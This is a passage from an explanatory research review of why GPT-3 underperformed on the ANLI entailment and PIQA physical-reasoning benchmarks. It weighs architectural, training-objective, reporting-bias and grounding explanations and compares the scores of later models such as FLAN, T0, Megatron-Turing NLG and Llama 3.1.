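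Suppose the premise is "The bank was steep, and Tom slid into the river", and the hypothesis is "Tom got wet". A bidirectional model can use "river" to work out what "bank" means, and "wet" to work out which part of the premise matters. GPT-3's representation of "bank" can't draw on "river", which comes later, and its representation of the premise can't draw on the hypothesis. GPT-3 can still compare the two texts, since "wet" can draw on "river", but only while processing the hypothesis and the tokens after it.

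Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3's left-to-right design might explain its low scores on WiC, ANLI and some reading tests. They had chosen left-to-right models because they make it straightforward to generate text and calculate its probability. If the explanation is right, a bidirectional model of the same size would be better at comparing texts, and larger left-to-right models would keep struggling. The explanation doesn't cover the shortfall on physics, because the question about cheese in the fridge is one short sentence, and GPT-3 can read all of it before answering.

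### The cost of not seeing what comes later

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave reading questions to 21 left-to-right models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came first, followed by the question and four answer options. With the passage last, they averaged 54.5%, about the same as with no passage, because they had to process the options without information from the passage. Bidirectional models such as BERT scored practically the same with either order. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points. In a separate comparison, the gap was half as large when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

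The mechanism is therefore real, but OpenAI's ANLI prompt already used the better order. The premise comes first, so the hypothesis and the three labels can draw on it. When Ok and Lee kept this order but blocked that path, accuracy fell by 26.8 points, which suggests that accuracy depends mainly on it. GPT-3 had this path and lacked only the reverse one, which would let the premise draw on the hypothesis.

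Other experiments give an idea of how much the reverse path helps. The simplest way to supply it is to repeat the whole prompt, so that the second copy of the premise can draw on the first copy of the hypothesis. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports 47 wins and no losses for repetition in 70 tests on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models that answered without reasoning first. When the models reasoned first, the effect ranged from neutral to slightly positive.

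In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), Samuel and Charpentier trained small models both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. Letting these models process the prompt in both directions raised their average score by a little over one point. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes models with one network that processes the input in both directions and another that generates the answer. Restricting the first network to one direction lowered the average score by 4.1 points after pretraining and 4.7 after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions.

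On the first round of ANLI (R1), GPT-3 scored 37 points below the best fine-tuned model. A handicap of one to five points would leave most of that gap unexplained, although an average over many tasks may understate the handicap on entailment.

### A small bidirectional model with 32 examples

Within months of GPT-3's release, Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, matched its SuperGLUE score with a bidirectional ALBERT model 785 times smaller. Their method, PET, turns each question into a text with a gap, which the model fills with "yes", "no" or "maybe" for entailment. They fine-tuned copies of ALBERT on 32 labelled examples per task, using several wordings of the gap text. They then used these copies to label up to 20,000 more examples and trained a final model on those. A variant, iPET, repeats the labelling over several generations.

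| SuperGLUE test set (%) | GPT-3, few-shot | ALBERT with PET | ALBERT with iPET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tasks | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| CB (entailment), accuracy | 75.6 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| RTE (entailment) | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 |

The extra unlabelled examples were not essential. On three of the tasks, the combined fine-tuned copies did slightly better than the final model. *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training* (2021) presents a method that beat iPET on the test set without unlabelled examples.

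But PET changes the model's weights, and this seems to matter a great deal. Schick and Schütze also tried XLNet, which can use context from both sides, with the same 32 examples. With PET, it scored 88.7% on CB and 60.4% on RTE. With the examples in the prompt and its weights unchanged, it scored 56.3% and 49.5%, so bidirectional context alone did not make it good at entailment.

Schick and Schütze applied the same training to GPT-2, which reads left to right like GPT-3, and to RoBERTa, a bidirectional model of about the same size. Averaged over CB, RTE and the reading test MultiRC, RoBERTa scored 63.7 and GPT-2 scored 52.0. That fits the hypothesis that bidirectional models do better on these tasks, but ALBERT, which is also bidirectional, scored 8 points higher than RoBERTa, at 71.8. Schick and Schütze pointed out that GPT-2 was also trained on different text.

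The WiC scores are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Given 32 direct examples, ALBERT scored at chance, as GPT-3 did, even though ALBERT's weights were updated. Both kinds of model could evidently do the task under other conditions. BERT-Large reached 69.6% after fine-tuning on the full training set, and the original GPT-3 reached 69.3% on the development set when the prompt had it write down the two meanings first.

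### Bidirectional models with unchanged weights

A fairer test of the hypothesis would give a bidirectional model the same prompts as GPT-3, without changing its weights. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, did this with DeBERTa, which came out a month after GPT-3. DeBERTa was trained to fill in missing tokens, so Samuel scored an answer by hiding each of its tokens in turn, together with the next two, and adding up the log-probabilities DeBERTa gave to the correct tokens. Samuel compared DeBERTa with the GPT-3 model closest in size.

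| Test (% correct) | GPT-3 1.3 billion, one-shot | DeBERTa 1.5 billion, one-shot | GPT-3 1.3 billion, few-shot | DeBERTa 1.5 billion, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 48.2 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| RTE | 49.5 | 64.1 | 50.9 | 62.2 |
| WiC | 49.2 | 50.3 | 53.0 | 50.8 |
| BoolQ | 63.7 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 82.1 |
| StoryCloze | 74.2 | 84.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| PIQA | 74.4 | 73.0 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| TriviaQA | 26.5 | 14.3 | 32.1 | 17.9 |

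The RTE result is the best evidence for the hypothesis so far. GPT-3's smaller relative scored at about chance, while DeBERTa was clearly above chance with the same prompts. The equal PIQA scores also fit, since reading direction shouldn't matter much there. But DeBERTa was still at chance on WiC, and its lead over the GPT-3 relative was about as large on the story-ending test StoryCloze as on RTE, so its advantage wasn't specific to comparing two texts. DeBERTa's training also used more than three times as much computing and a smaller, cleaner collection of text, so reading direction may not be the main reason for its lead.

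Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, removed most of these differences by training 24 models of up to 6.7 billion parameters from scratch on the same text. They varied the reading direction and the kind of token to predict. The table compares their left-to-right models with their fully bidirectional ones on two entailment tests, MultiNLI (three labels) and RTE (two labels).

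| Parameters | MultiNLI zero-shot, left to right | MultiNLI zero-shot, bidirectional | RTE fine-tuned, left to right | RTE fine-tuned, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 53.6 | 52.2 | 75.1 | 82.3 |
| 2.7 billion | 55.1 | 55.6 | 83.0 | 85.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 55.3 | 54.0 | 81.2 | 87.7 |

The bidirectional models had no consistent advantage in judging entailment with their weights unchanged, but after fine-tuning they were ahead at every size in the table. Bidirectional reading probably accounts for part of the gap between GPT-3 and the fine-tuned ANLI record holders, RoBERTa and XLNet, but it seems to help mainly after fine-tuning. However, the bidirectional models learned to predict only the 15% of tokens that were hidden, which gave them far fewer predictions to learn from and may have lowered their zero-shot scores.

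*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found the same pattern on a larger scale. It compared left-to-right models with models that have a bidirectional encoder, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters. After pretraining, the left-to-right models scored much higher on average across 13 tasks, both zero-shot and few-shot. After instruction tuning, the models with a bidirectional encoder did much better on ANLI, while the left-to-right models did better on the science test ARC. The instruction data probably included ANLI's own training questions, so this result is closer to fine-tuning than to GPT-3's few-shot evaluation.

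Most leading language models since GPT-3 still process text from left to right, and they have scored far higher on ANLI, as the next section shows. Their scores rule out the strong version of the hypothesis, that a left-to-right model can't compare two texts. It remains possible that processing text in one direction makes the comparison harder, and that a model needs more size, more training or written intermediate steps to compensate.

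### Equal weight for every token

GPT-3's training minimised the average

loss = −(1/N) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token N | all earlier tokens)]

Training maximizes a sum of log probabilities in which every token has equal weight, whether it is a comma or the outcome of an experiment. In the sentence "She left the cheese in the fridge, and an hour later it was still firm," only "firm" depends much on physics. If the model learns to give that word a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the sum rises by log 2, or about 0.69. Raising the probability of fourteen ordinary words by 5% each would increase it by almost as much. Training therefore favors the two improvements about equally, although only the first depends on the fact that fridges keep food cold.

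Brown and colleagues suspected that the pretraining objective of predicting words might eventually limit any language model, whether it reads text in one direction or both. They cited earlier work that had benefited from focusing predictions on names and other entities, and suggested learning the objective from people instead.

Training weights all tokens equally, but tokens the model gave a low probability change its parameters much more. The correction for the right token is 1 minus the probability the model gave it, so a token predicted with 99% certainty hardly changes the parameters. But sentences whose next word depends on an unstated physical fact, or on exactly what a premise implies, may be rare in the training data.

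This explanation covers both shortfalls, but it doesn't make clear which tasks GPT-3 should do poorly on. Answers to trivia questions are also rare in text, yet GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA. Its arithmetic also improved sharply with model size under the same training objective, so something else must explain why it improved so much more at arithmetic than at judging entailment.

Most experiments with the training objective have changed which tokens the model predicts, rather than how much weight each token gets. Samuel and Charpentier trained models with 470 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. When no text was repeated, devoting a small part of training to filling in hidden tokens raised PIQA accuracy from 69.7% to about 70.5%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score. The gain was about six points when the models went through the same small text collection 128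 times, but GPT-3 went through Wikipedia, its most repeated source, only 3.4 times. In the larger models that Artetxe and colleagues trained, adding hidden tokens to left-to-right training lowered PIQA accuracy from 76.2% to 75.5%. Neither experiment gave more weight to important words, and nobody seems to have tried that at GPT-3's size.

The success of later models is weaker evidence against this explanation than against the one about reading direction, because many of them went through instruction tuning, which changes the objective. Zhang and colleagues, for example, computed the loss only on the answer's tokens during tuning. If such models do better, the new weighting may be part of the reason, but tuning also supplies labelled examples, and the two effects are hard to separate.

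### What people leave out of their writing

People write about what is unusual or important and skip what every reader knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They found that a large collection of text mentioned murder far more often than exhaling. A model that estimated how common events are from these frequencies would wrongly rank murder above exhaling.

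The number of reports of an event depends on two things:

reports of an event = number of times it happens × share of those cases that someone writes about

Suppose cheese in a fridge stays solid 999 times out of 1,000 and melts once, because of a power cut. If people write about one in a million uneventful cases and one in a hundred power cuts, reports of melted cheese will outnumber reports of solid cheese by about ten to one. These figures are invented, but they show how a model could learn the text accurately and still be wrong about the world.

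The problem is less severe when a model can infer an unreported outcome from facts that people do write down. Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested how well models do this in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* Pretrained models estimated the likelihood of common but seldom-mentioned events better than raw text frequencies would suggest, but they overestimated the likelihood of very rare events, which made part of the bias worse.

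Reporting bias would explain why GPT-3 could do well on PIQA and still fail on the cheese question, since people write down instructions but leave out obvious outcomes. It also fits the ART test, where text-davinci-002 was near chance on comparisons of size, since few people write that a country is longer than a town. Reporting bias explains little of the shortfall on ANLI, where the premise supplies most of the facts about people, places and dates.

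### Experience and meaning

Yonatan Bisk, who led the work on PIQA, also led *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), which argues that text doesn't contain everything needed to understand it, because writers rely on experience that their readers share. The paper describes five stages of learning: from small collections of text, from the whole web, from sight and sound, from acting in the world, and from dealing with other people. GPT-3 belongs to the web stage. Brown and colleagues cited this paper when they wrote that language models lack much of the context people have about the world.

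Bender and Koller (2020) argue more generally in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it receives. They define form as the visible marks of language, and meaning as the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. They reason that such a system can't learn this relation because it has no access to what speakers intend to convey.

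In their best-known illustration, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other person describes a newly invented coconut catapult and asks how it worked out. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope and can't build the device, so it can only send something that sounds like a fitting reply. When the person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, a reply that only sounds fitting doesn't help.

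Unlike the octopus, GPT-3 was trained on text that includes descriptions of bears, ropes and catapults by people who had handled them or seen them in use, and explanations of why some devices fail. Even a reader who has never touched such things could learn many relations between them from this text, such as which materials bend and what heat does to them. A model could use those relations to predict what a new device would do. Bender and Koller could answer that a correct prediction isn't the same as understanding. That may be right, but then their argument no longer gives a reason to expect a low score on PIQA or a wrong answer about cheese, and it can't be tested by checking a model's answers.

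Text carries a good deal of usable physical knowledge. Without demonstrations, the left-to-right models that Artetxe and colleagues trained on text alone scored 65.3% on PIQA at 125 million parameters and 76.2% at 6.7 billion. On PROST, fine-tuning on written questions made a model much better at telling which objects break. Wording cues may have helped in both cases. But ChatGPT's near-human score on ART is hard to explain if a model needs a body or eyes to answer questions of this kind.

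Lack of physical experience is a weak explanation for GPT-3's shortfall on ANLI. Many ANLI questions require outside knowledge, but RoBERTa had no more physical experience than GPT-3, and after fine-tuning it scored twice as high on R1, the benchmark's first round.

### Models trained on images

If GPT-3 falls short on physical common sense because it lacks physical experience, a model trained on images as well as text should do better on written questions about physics. A clean test needs two models with the same design and the same training text, only one of which also learned from images. *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2021) came close to this. It compared two models trained on images or video with text-only versions, using only language as input. The models trained on images or video did not do significantly better on the tests,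 which included commonsense questions.

A more recent approach supplies an image along with the question. *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination* (2026) includes a trial in which two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, received images generated from written commonsense questions. Both struggled to answer accurately. The researchers suspected that these models focus on the image and neglect the wording, because their training mainly teaches them to match text to pictures. Images helped in only some of the paper's examples. Both models date from 2023, so the result may not hold for current ones.

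Newer image-trained models also have gaps in basic mechanics. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tests such models with questions about pictured scenes. Accuracy ranges from 25%, about the level of random guessing, to 85%, scored by OpenAI's o4-mini on questions about Newton's first law. The larger GPT-5 scored 70% on questions about centres of mass and 70% on those about balanced levers. Training on images therefore doesn't guarantee a grasp of simple physics, though the test has no text-only comparison to measure how much the images contributed.

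These results count against the idea that adding pictures would have fixed GPT-3's trouble with physics. They count less against *Experience Grounds Language*, which treats seeing as one stage and acting in the world as a later one. A photograph of a fridge doesn't show what happens to the cheese inside over the next hour. A model that moved objects and observed the results might learn this more easily, but testing that would require training such a model and giving it the same written questions as a text-only model.

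## What later models scored on the same tests

GPT-3 scored near chance on ANLI, but in 2021 FLAN, a smaller model from Google, scored between 44% and 48% on the test's three rounds without any demonstrations. PIQA scores hardly changed in the same period. GPT-3's successors differ from it in size, amount of training text and whether they were instruction-tuned, so their scores help to show what GPT-3 lacked.

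Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was the largest of these early successors. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) report its scores in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* presents FLAN alongside LaMDA-PT, the same model before instruction tuning. The newest ANLI scores in the table come from Madaan and colleagues, who tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. Figures are percentages of correct answers, and a dash means no score is given for that round.

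| Model (parameters) | Date | Demonstrations | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | May 2020 | 0 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 34.5 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | May 2020 | up to 50 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 40.2 |
| LaMDA-PT (137 billion) | 2021 | 0 | 39.6 | 39.9 | 39.3 |
| FLAN (137 billion, instruction-tuned) | 2021 | 0 | 47.7 | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| FLAN (137 billion, instruction-tuned) | 2021 | 6 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
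| Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) | 2022 | 0 | – | 36.6 | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) | 2022 | 1 | – | 39.7 | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) | 2022 | up to 50 | – | 39.6 | – |
| Best of six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models (up to 405 billion) | November 2024 | up to about 10 | – | – | at most 70 |
| Best fine-tuned systems when GPT-3 came out | 2020 | fine-tuned | 73.8 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

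### Three times the size

Comparing Megatron-Turing NLG with GPT-3 comes close to testing the effect of size alone. Both models read from left to right and can process up to 2,048 tokens at once. Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3's 300 billion. Smith and colleagues tested it with nearly the same ANLI prompt as Brown and colleagues, and with the same numbers of demonstrations. Size is the main difference between the models, but Megatron-Turing NLG's training text was also newer and came from a different mix of sources.

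On R2, the larger model scored 39.6% with demonstrations, about four standard errors above chance, while GPT-3 had scored at chance. The 5.6-point difference between them is 2.6 times its standard error, so tripling the size probably gave the model a real but modest ability. Its score was about a third of the way from chance to the 51.4% scored by InfoBERT, a fine-tuned system.

One example raised the R2 score by three points, and further examples added nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest that the first example shows the answer format and that the others, which are about unrelated subjects, provide no new knowledge. The rise is 1.4 standard errors, so it may also be due to chance.

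The same paper supports the suspicion that the scoring method caused GPT-3's 0.0% on WiC, the test of word meanings, when the prompt had no demonstrations. Smith and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and their model scored 48.6% without demonstrations, about what guessing would give. With demonstrations, it reached 58.5%, compared with 55.3% for the smaller GPT-3, so size helped little here too.

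### Demonstrations and hidden ability on HANS

Smith and colleagues also tested their model on HANS, an entailment test with 30,000 sentence pairs that a program generated from templates. HANS is meant to catch models that accept any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. In an invented pair in the same style, the premise is "The nurse behind the guards slept" and the hypothesis is "The guards slept". The hypothesis doesn't follow, even though all its words appear in the premise in the same order. HANS has two labels, so guessing gives 50%.

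| HANS (% correct) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 54.8 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) | 51.6 | 60.0 | 73.2 |

The larger model's score rose from chance level to 73.2% without any change to its weights. Part of the gain came from the answer format. Without demonstrations, the model put an average of 70% of its probability on the words "True" and "False", and two demonstrations raised this to 100%. The demonstrations also reduced a strong preference for one of the two labels.

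That preference still affected accuracy when the model was given demonstrations. With two demonstrations, accuracy was 70.2%, and it rose to 73% when both had the same label, which offset the bias. Using more demonstrations and moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 78.6%. These adjustments seem to rely on the answers to the test questions, so 78.6% is a better measure of what the model could distinguish than of how well it would do on new questions.

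Format and bias don't explain everything. HANS covers 30 types of sentence construction. When the demonstrations could include the same type as the question, adding more of them raised accuracy substantially. When they came only from other types, adding more tended to lower accuracy, although the fully trained model did better than snapshots from earlier in training. Smith and colleagues concluded that learning from a prompt can be as narrow as fine-tuning. This counts against the hope that few-shot testing would keep models from picking up the regularities of one dataset.

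A model can therefore score at chance zero-shot and still have a considerable ability to judge entailment. This is a reason to discount GPT-3's zero-shot ANLI scores, but a weaker reason to discount its few-shot score on R2, which demonstrations did not raise. GPT-3 has no HANS score in this comparison, so it is unclear whether it had the same hidden ability.

### More text

LaMDA-PT has fewer parameters than GPT-3 but did better on every round of ANLI without demonstrations. Google's team used GPT-3's prompts unchanged. Over all 3,200 questions, LaMDA-PT leads by 4.8 points, about four standard errors. Google's collection of training text was almost five times as large as OpenAI's and included dialogue and computer code. Model size can't explain the lead, but the scores aren't enough to separate the effect of more text from that of different text.

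Madaan and colleagues measured the effect of the amount of training text more directly, by testing their own 8- and 70-billion-parameter models at intervals during training, with four demonstrations. On R3, the larger model started to improve after about 250 billion tokens and passed a fine-tuned BERT's score after 500 billion. GPT-3's training stopped at 300 billion tokens and Megatron-Turing NLG's at 270 billion.

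By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 70-billion-parameter model had used about

6 × 70 billion × 500 billion = 2.1 × 10²³ operations

when it passed BERT. That is two thirds of what GPT-3's training took. OpenAI might therefore have obtained a better ANLI score from the same computing budget by training a smaller model on more text. The evidence is only suggestive, because the newer model also had a different data mix and a different prompt format. The milestone is also a low one. BERT scored 43.5% on R3 in the original ANLI experiments, only three points more than GPT-3.

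Smaller models seem to need more text before they improve. After 2 trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model was still no better than guessing on HANS, SNLI and MultiNLI. Meta's released model of the same size did better after longer training. Megatron-Turing NLG also improved on HANS as it trained. Some of GPT-3's flat curves might therefore have risen with more training text.

### Instruction tuning without entailment tasks

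Google's team made FLAN by fine-tuning LaMDA-PT on datasets they had rewritten as instructions. They grouped a pool of 62 datasets into twelve kinds of task and trained a separate version for each kind they wanted to test. The version tested on ANLI was tuned without any entailment datasets. The team also left out the paraphrase datasets, which test whether two sentences mean the same thing, because that task is so close to entailment.

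This tuning raised LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores by 8.1 points on R1, 4.0 on R2 and 7.7 on R3. FLAN scored 13.1 points higher than zero-shot GPT-3 on R1, but LaMDA-PT was already about 5 points ahead of GPT-3 before the tuning. Some of the 8.1-point gain may be due to the prompts, since FLAN's prompts listed the possible answers and used the team's own wordings, while LaMDA-PT received GPT-3's prompt.

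The tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining, so it probably did more to bring out an ability LaMDA-PT already had than to create a new one. If GPT-3 had a similar hidden ability, its scores understated what it could do. However, GPT-3 learned from less text than LaMDA-PT, so it may have had less of this ability.

FLAN was still trained on related tasks, including reading tests such as BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. An entailment item becomes much the same task when its hypothesis is rewritten as a question. This training gave FLAN far less help than a fine-tuned system gets from ANLI's own training examples, but more than GPT-3 had.

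Six demonstrations lowered FLAN's average score by two to four points on each of the three ANLI rounds, although they raised its average across the entailment tests. A model that can already follow the instruction has less to gain from examples, and ANLI's long passages may interfere. GPT-3, by contrast, had its only clear success with demonstrations, on R3.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tried the same idea with T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. They left all entailment datasets out of its training data, reasoning that people can judge entailment without being trained to. They also left out every dataset on which OpenAI had tested GPT-3, but unlike Google's team they kept the paraphrase tasks.

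T0 beat zero-shot GPT-3 on every entailment test, including ANLI. Its ANLI results were worse than FLAN's, but T0++, a version trained on more datasets and still without entailment, matched them. T0's ability to read its input in both directions doesn't by itself explain its lead over GPT-3, because the model Sanh and colleagues started from can do the same and didn't beat GPT-3 on entailment before the tuning. This agrees with the earlier evidence that bidirectional reading helps mainly after fine-tuning.

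Google's team found that instruction tuning lowered the average score on unfamiliar tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion. Sanh's team suspected that its greater variety of prompts, or T0's original training on filling in hidden text, explained the different results.

### Learned prompts and reading direction

FLAN also provides evidence on whether left-to-right reading held GPT-3 back. Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a few lists of numbers, which are placed before the input as if they represented words. Google's team learned ten such lists for each SuperGLUE task, using either 32 labelled examples or the full training set. They again removed related tasks from the instruction tuning. The table gives accuracy on the development sets.

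| Task | LaMDA-PT, 32 examples | FLAN, 32 examples | LaMDA-PT, full set | FLAN, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment) | 55.4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 98.2 |
| RTE (entailment) | 52.4 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 91.7 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 51.6 | 57.8 | 54.9 | 74.0 |

When an algorithm used the full training sets to find a good input, FLAN came close to the fine-tuned records from GPT-3's time on RTE (92.5% on the test set) and WiC (76.1%). It passed the record on CB, though CB has only 56 development questions. FLAN reads from left to right, as GPT-3 does, so a left-to-right model can compare two texts well without task-specific changes to its weights if it has been instruction-tuned and the algorithm has enough labels.

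On WiC, neither the tuning nor the labels were enough on their own. LaMDA-PT stayed near chance even with the full training set, and FLAN needed far more than 32 examples to do well.

### Llama and Mistral in 2024

Madaan and colleagues tested only base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Their prompt gave each possible label a letter, and they took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Without demonstrations, all six models did poorly on ANLI. One demonstration raised accuracy sharply, going beyond three or four added little, and accuracy stopped improving at around ten.

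With demonstrations, the larger models scored far above the fine-tuned BERT on R3, but none exceeded 70%. The best may have been almost 30 points ahead of GPT-3 without instruction tuning. Pretraining alone can therefore produce much of the ability that GPT-3 lacked. The largest of the six, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, is smaller than Megatron-Turing NLG, so size alone can't explain the improvement.

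Fine-tuned systems had also improved by then. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised the ANLI record from 68.1% to 69.3%, presumably for all three rounds together, by training a version of DeBERTa to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its internal representations. The questions differ from those in the R3 test of Llama and Mistral, so the scores don't show which approach was ahead. They do suggest that models prompted with a few examples no longer trailed fine-tuned ones by the wide margin of 2020. Both kinds of model still scored well below the 85% or so that a single crowdworker would probably get.

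### PIQA barely moved

The next table gives PIQA scores from the same period. Gopher is a model from DeepMind, whose score Smith and colleagues include for comparison.

| Model | Date | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot (demonstrations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 82.3 (50) |
| FLAN | 2021 | 80.9 | – | 82.1 (10) |
| Gopher | 2021 | 81.8 | – | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 83.2 (50) |

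All the scores lie within three points of each other, and each has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Megatron-Turing NLG, which is about three times the size of GPT-3, scored 0.9 points higher in the few-shot test. That gain is in line with GPT-3's own curve, which rose by about 2.1 points per tenfold increase in size over its last stretch. At that rate, tripling the size would add about 1 point.

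Instruction tuning helped greatly on ANLI, but on the test of physical common sense it left FLAN level with GPT-3. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* attributes this to instructions being largely redundant when a task already amounts to continuing a text. Instructions can even lower scores. On HellaSwag, which has a similar format, T0's median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed them.

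Prompted models still had room to improve on PIQA, where UNICORN, a fine-tuned system, scored 90.1% and humans score 94.9%. Fine-tuning may have added physical knowledge that the prompted models lacked, or it may have taught UNICORN which kind of answer PIQA's writers preferred. Neither tripling the number of parameters nor training on other tasks closed the prompted models' gap with UNICORN.

### Different prompts and older questions

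Small changes in procedure can shift these scores as much as a new model does. Sanh and colleagues reran GPT-3 on RTE through OpenAI's public service. With the prompt from the 2020 paper, it scored 58.8%, compared with the published 63.5%. Its median score across nine other wordings was 53.0%, close to chance. FLAN's and T0's scores are averages or medians over several wordings, while GPT-3's come from a single prompt that its makers had probably selected. This favours GPT-3, so the later models' advantage on entailment may be larger than the figures suggest.

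On the high school part of the reading exam RACE, Megatron-Turing NLG scored 47.9% with demonstrations, barely more than GPT-3's 46.8%, while Gopher scored 71.6%. Smith and colleagues point out that Gopher's prompt had a different format. RACE was among the tests whose curve looked nearly flat in 2020, far below fine-tuned systems. Gopher's result suggests that some of this flatness came from how OpenAI posed the questions, though Gopher is also a different model.

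PIQA and ANLI have been on the web since 2019, so there is growing concern that their questions have leaked into models' training text. Google's team repeated OpenAI's overlap search on FLAN's training text. The search flagged 986 of the 1,000 questions in ANLI's R1 and 979 in R2, but more than 97% of these overlaps were in the premises, probably because the training text included a newer copy of Wikipedia. In R3, the search found no overlap for 718 of 1,200 questions. FLAN scored 45.3% on those and 44.2% on the full set, so there was no sign that leaked questions had raised its score.

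PIQA is more exposed to overlap with training text. The search flagged about half of its development questions, and in 93 of them both the goal and the solution overlapped with the training text. The overlap seems to have had little effect on FLAN's score. Meta later estimated that overlap added about eight points to Llama 3's PIQA scores. That estimate is probably too high, but even half of it would exceed the difference between the highest and lowest PIQA scores in the table. PIQA scores from models with newer training text are therefore hard to compare with GPT-3's.

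### Whether the tests still separate strong models

In late 2024, ANLI still separated the Llama models by size. Larger models scored higher on R3, and the best scores left plenty of room for improvement. On some other entailment tests, the best models had reached 80% to 90%. αNLI, which tests explanations for a story's ending, no longer separated the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama model's MultiNLI answers, concentrating on those marked wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. They did not do the same for ANLI, so it is unknown how many of the remaining errors on that test are real.

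Even in 2022, PIQA could barely separate the strongest prompted models. The 2026 comparison by Gevers and Daelemans shows that it can still rank models of varied ability, since 23 open models kept roughly the same order when the questions were reworded. But a difference of one or two points between two leading models means little because of sampling error and the disputed answers.

These scores don't show how well the leading models of 2026 would do, since those models are much stronger and often reason at length before answering. None of the models in the two tables reasoned this way, and the newest ones also had no instruction tuning. In 2024, none of six base models scored above 70% on R3, but later training and written reasoning could both raise that limit.

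Developers have published few entailment scores for later models, which makes GPT-3's weakest result of 2020 one of the hardest to compare with later work. Madaan and colleagues write that GPT-3's paper was the only one presenting a large language model to report such a score, but they overlook Megatron-Turing NLG.
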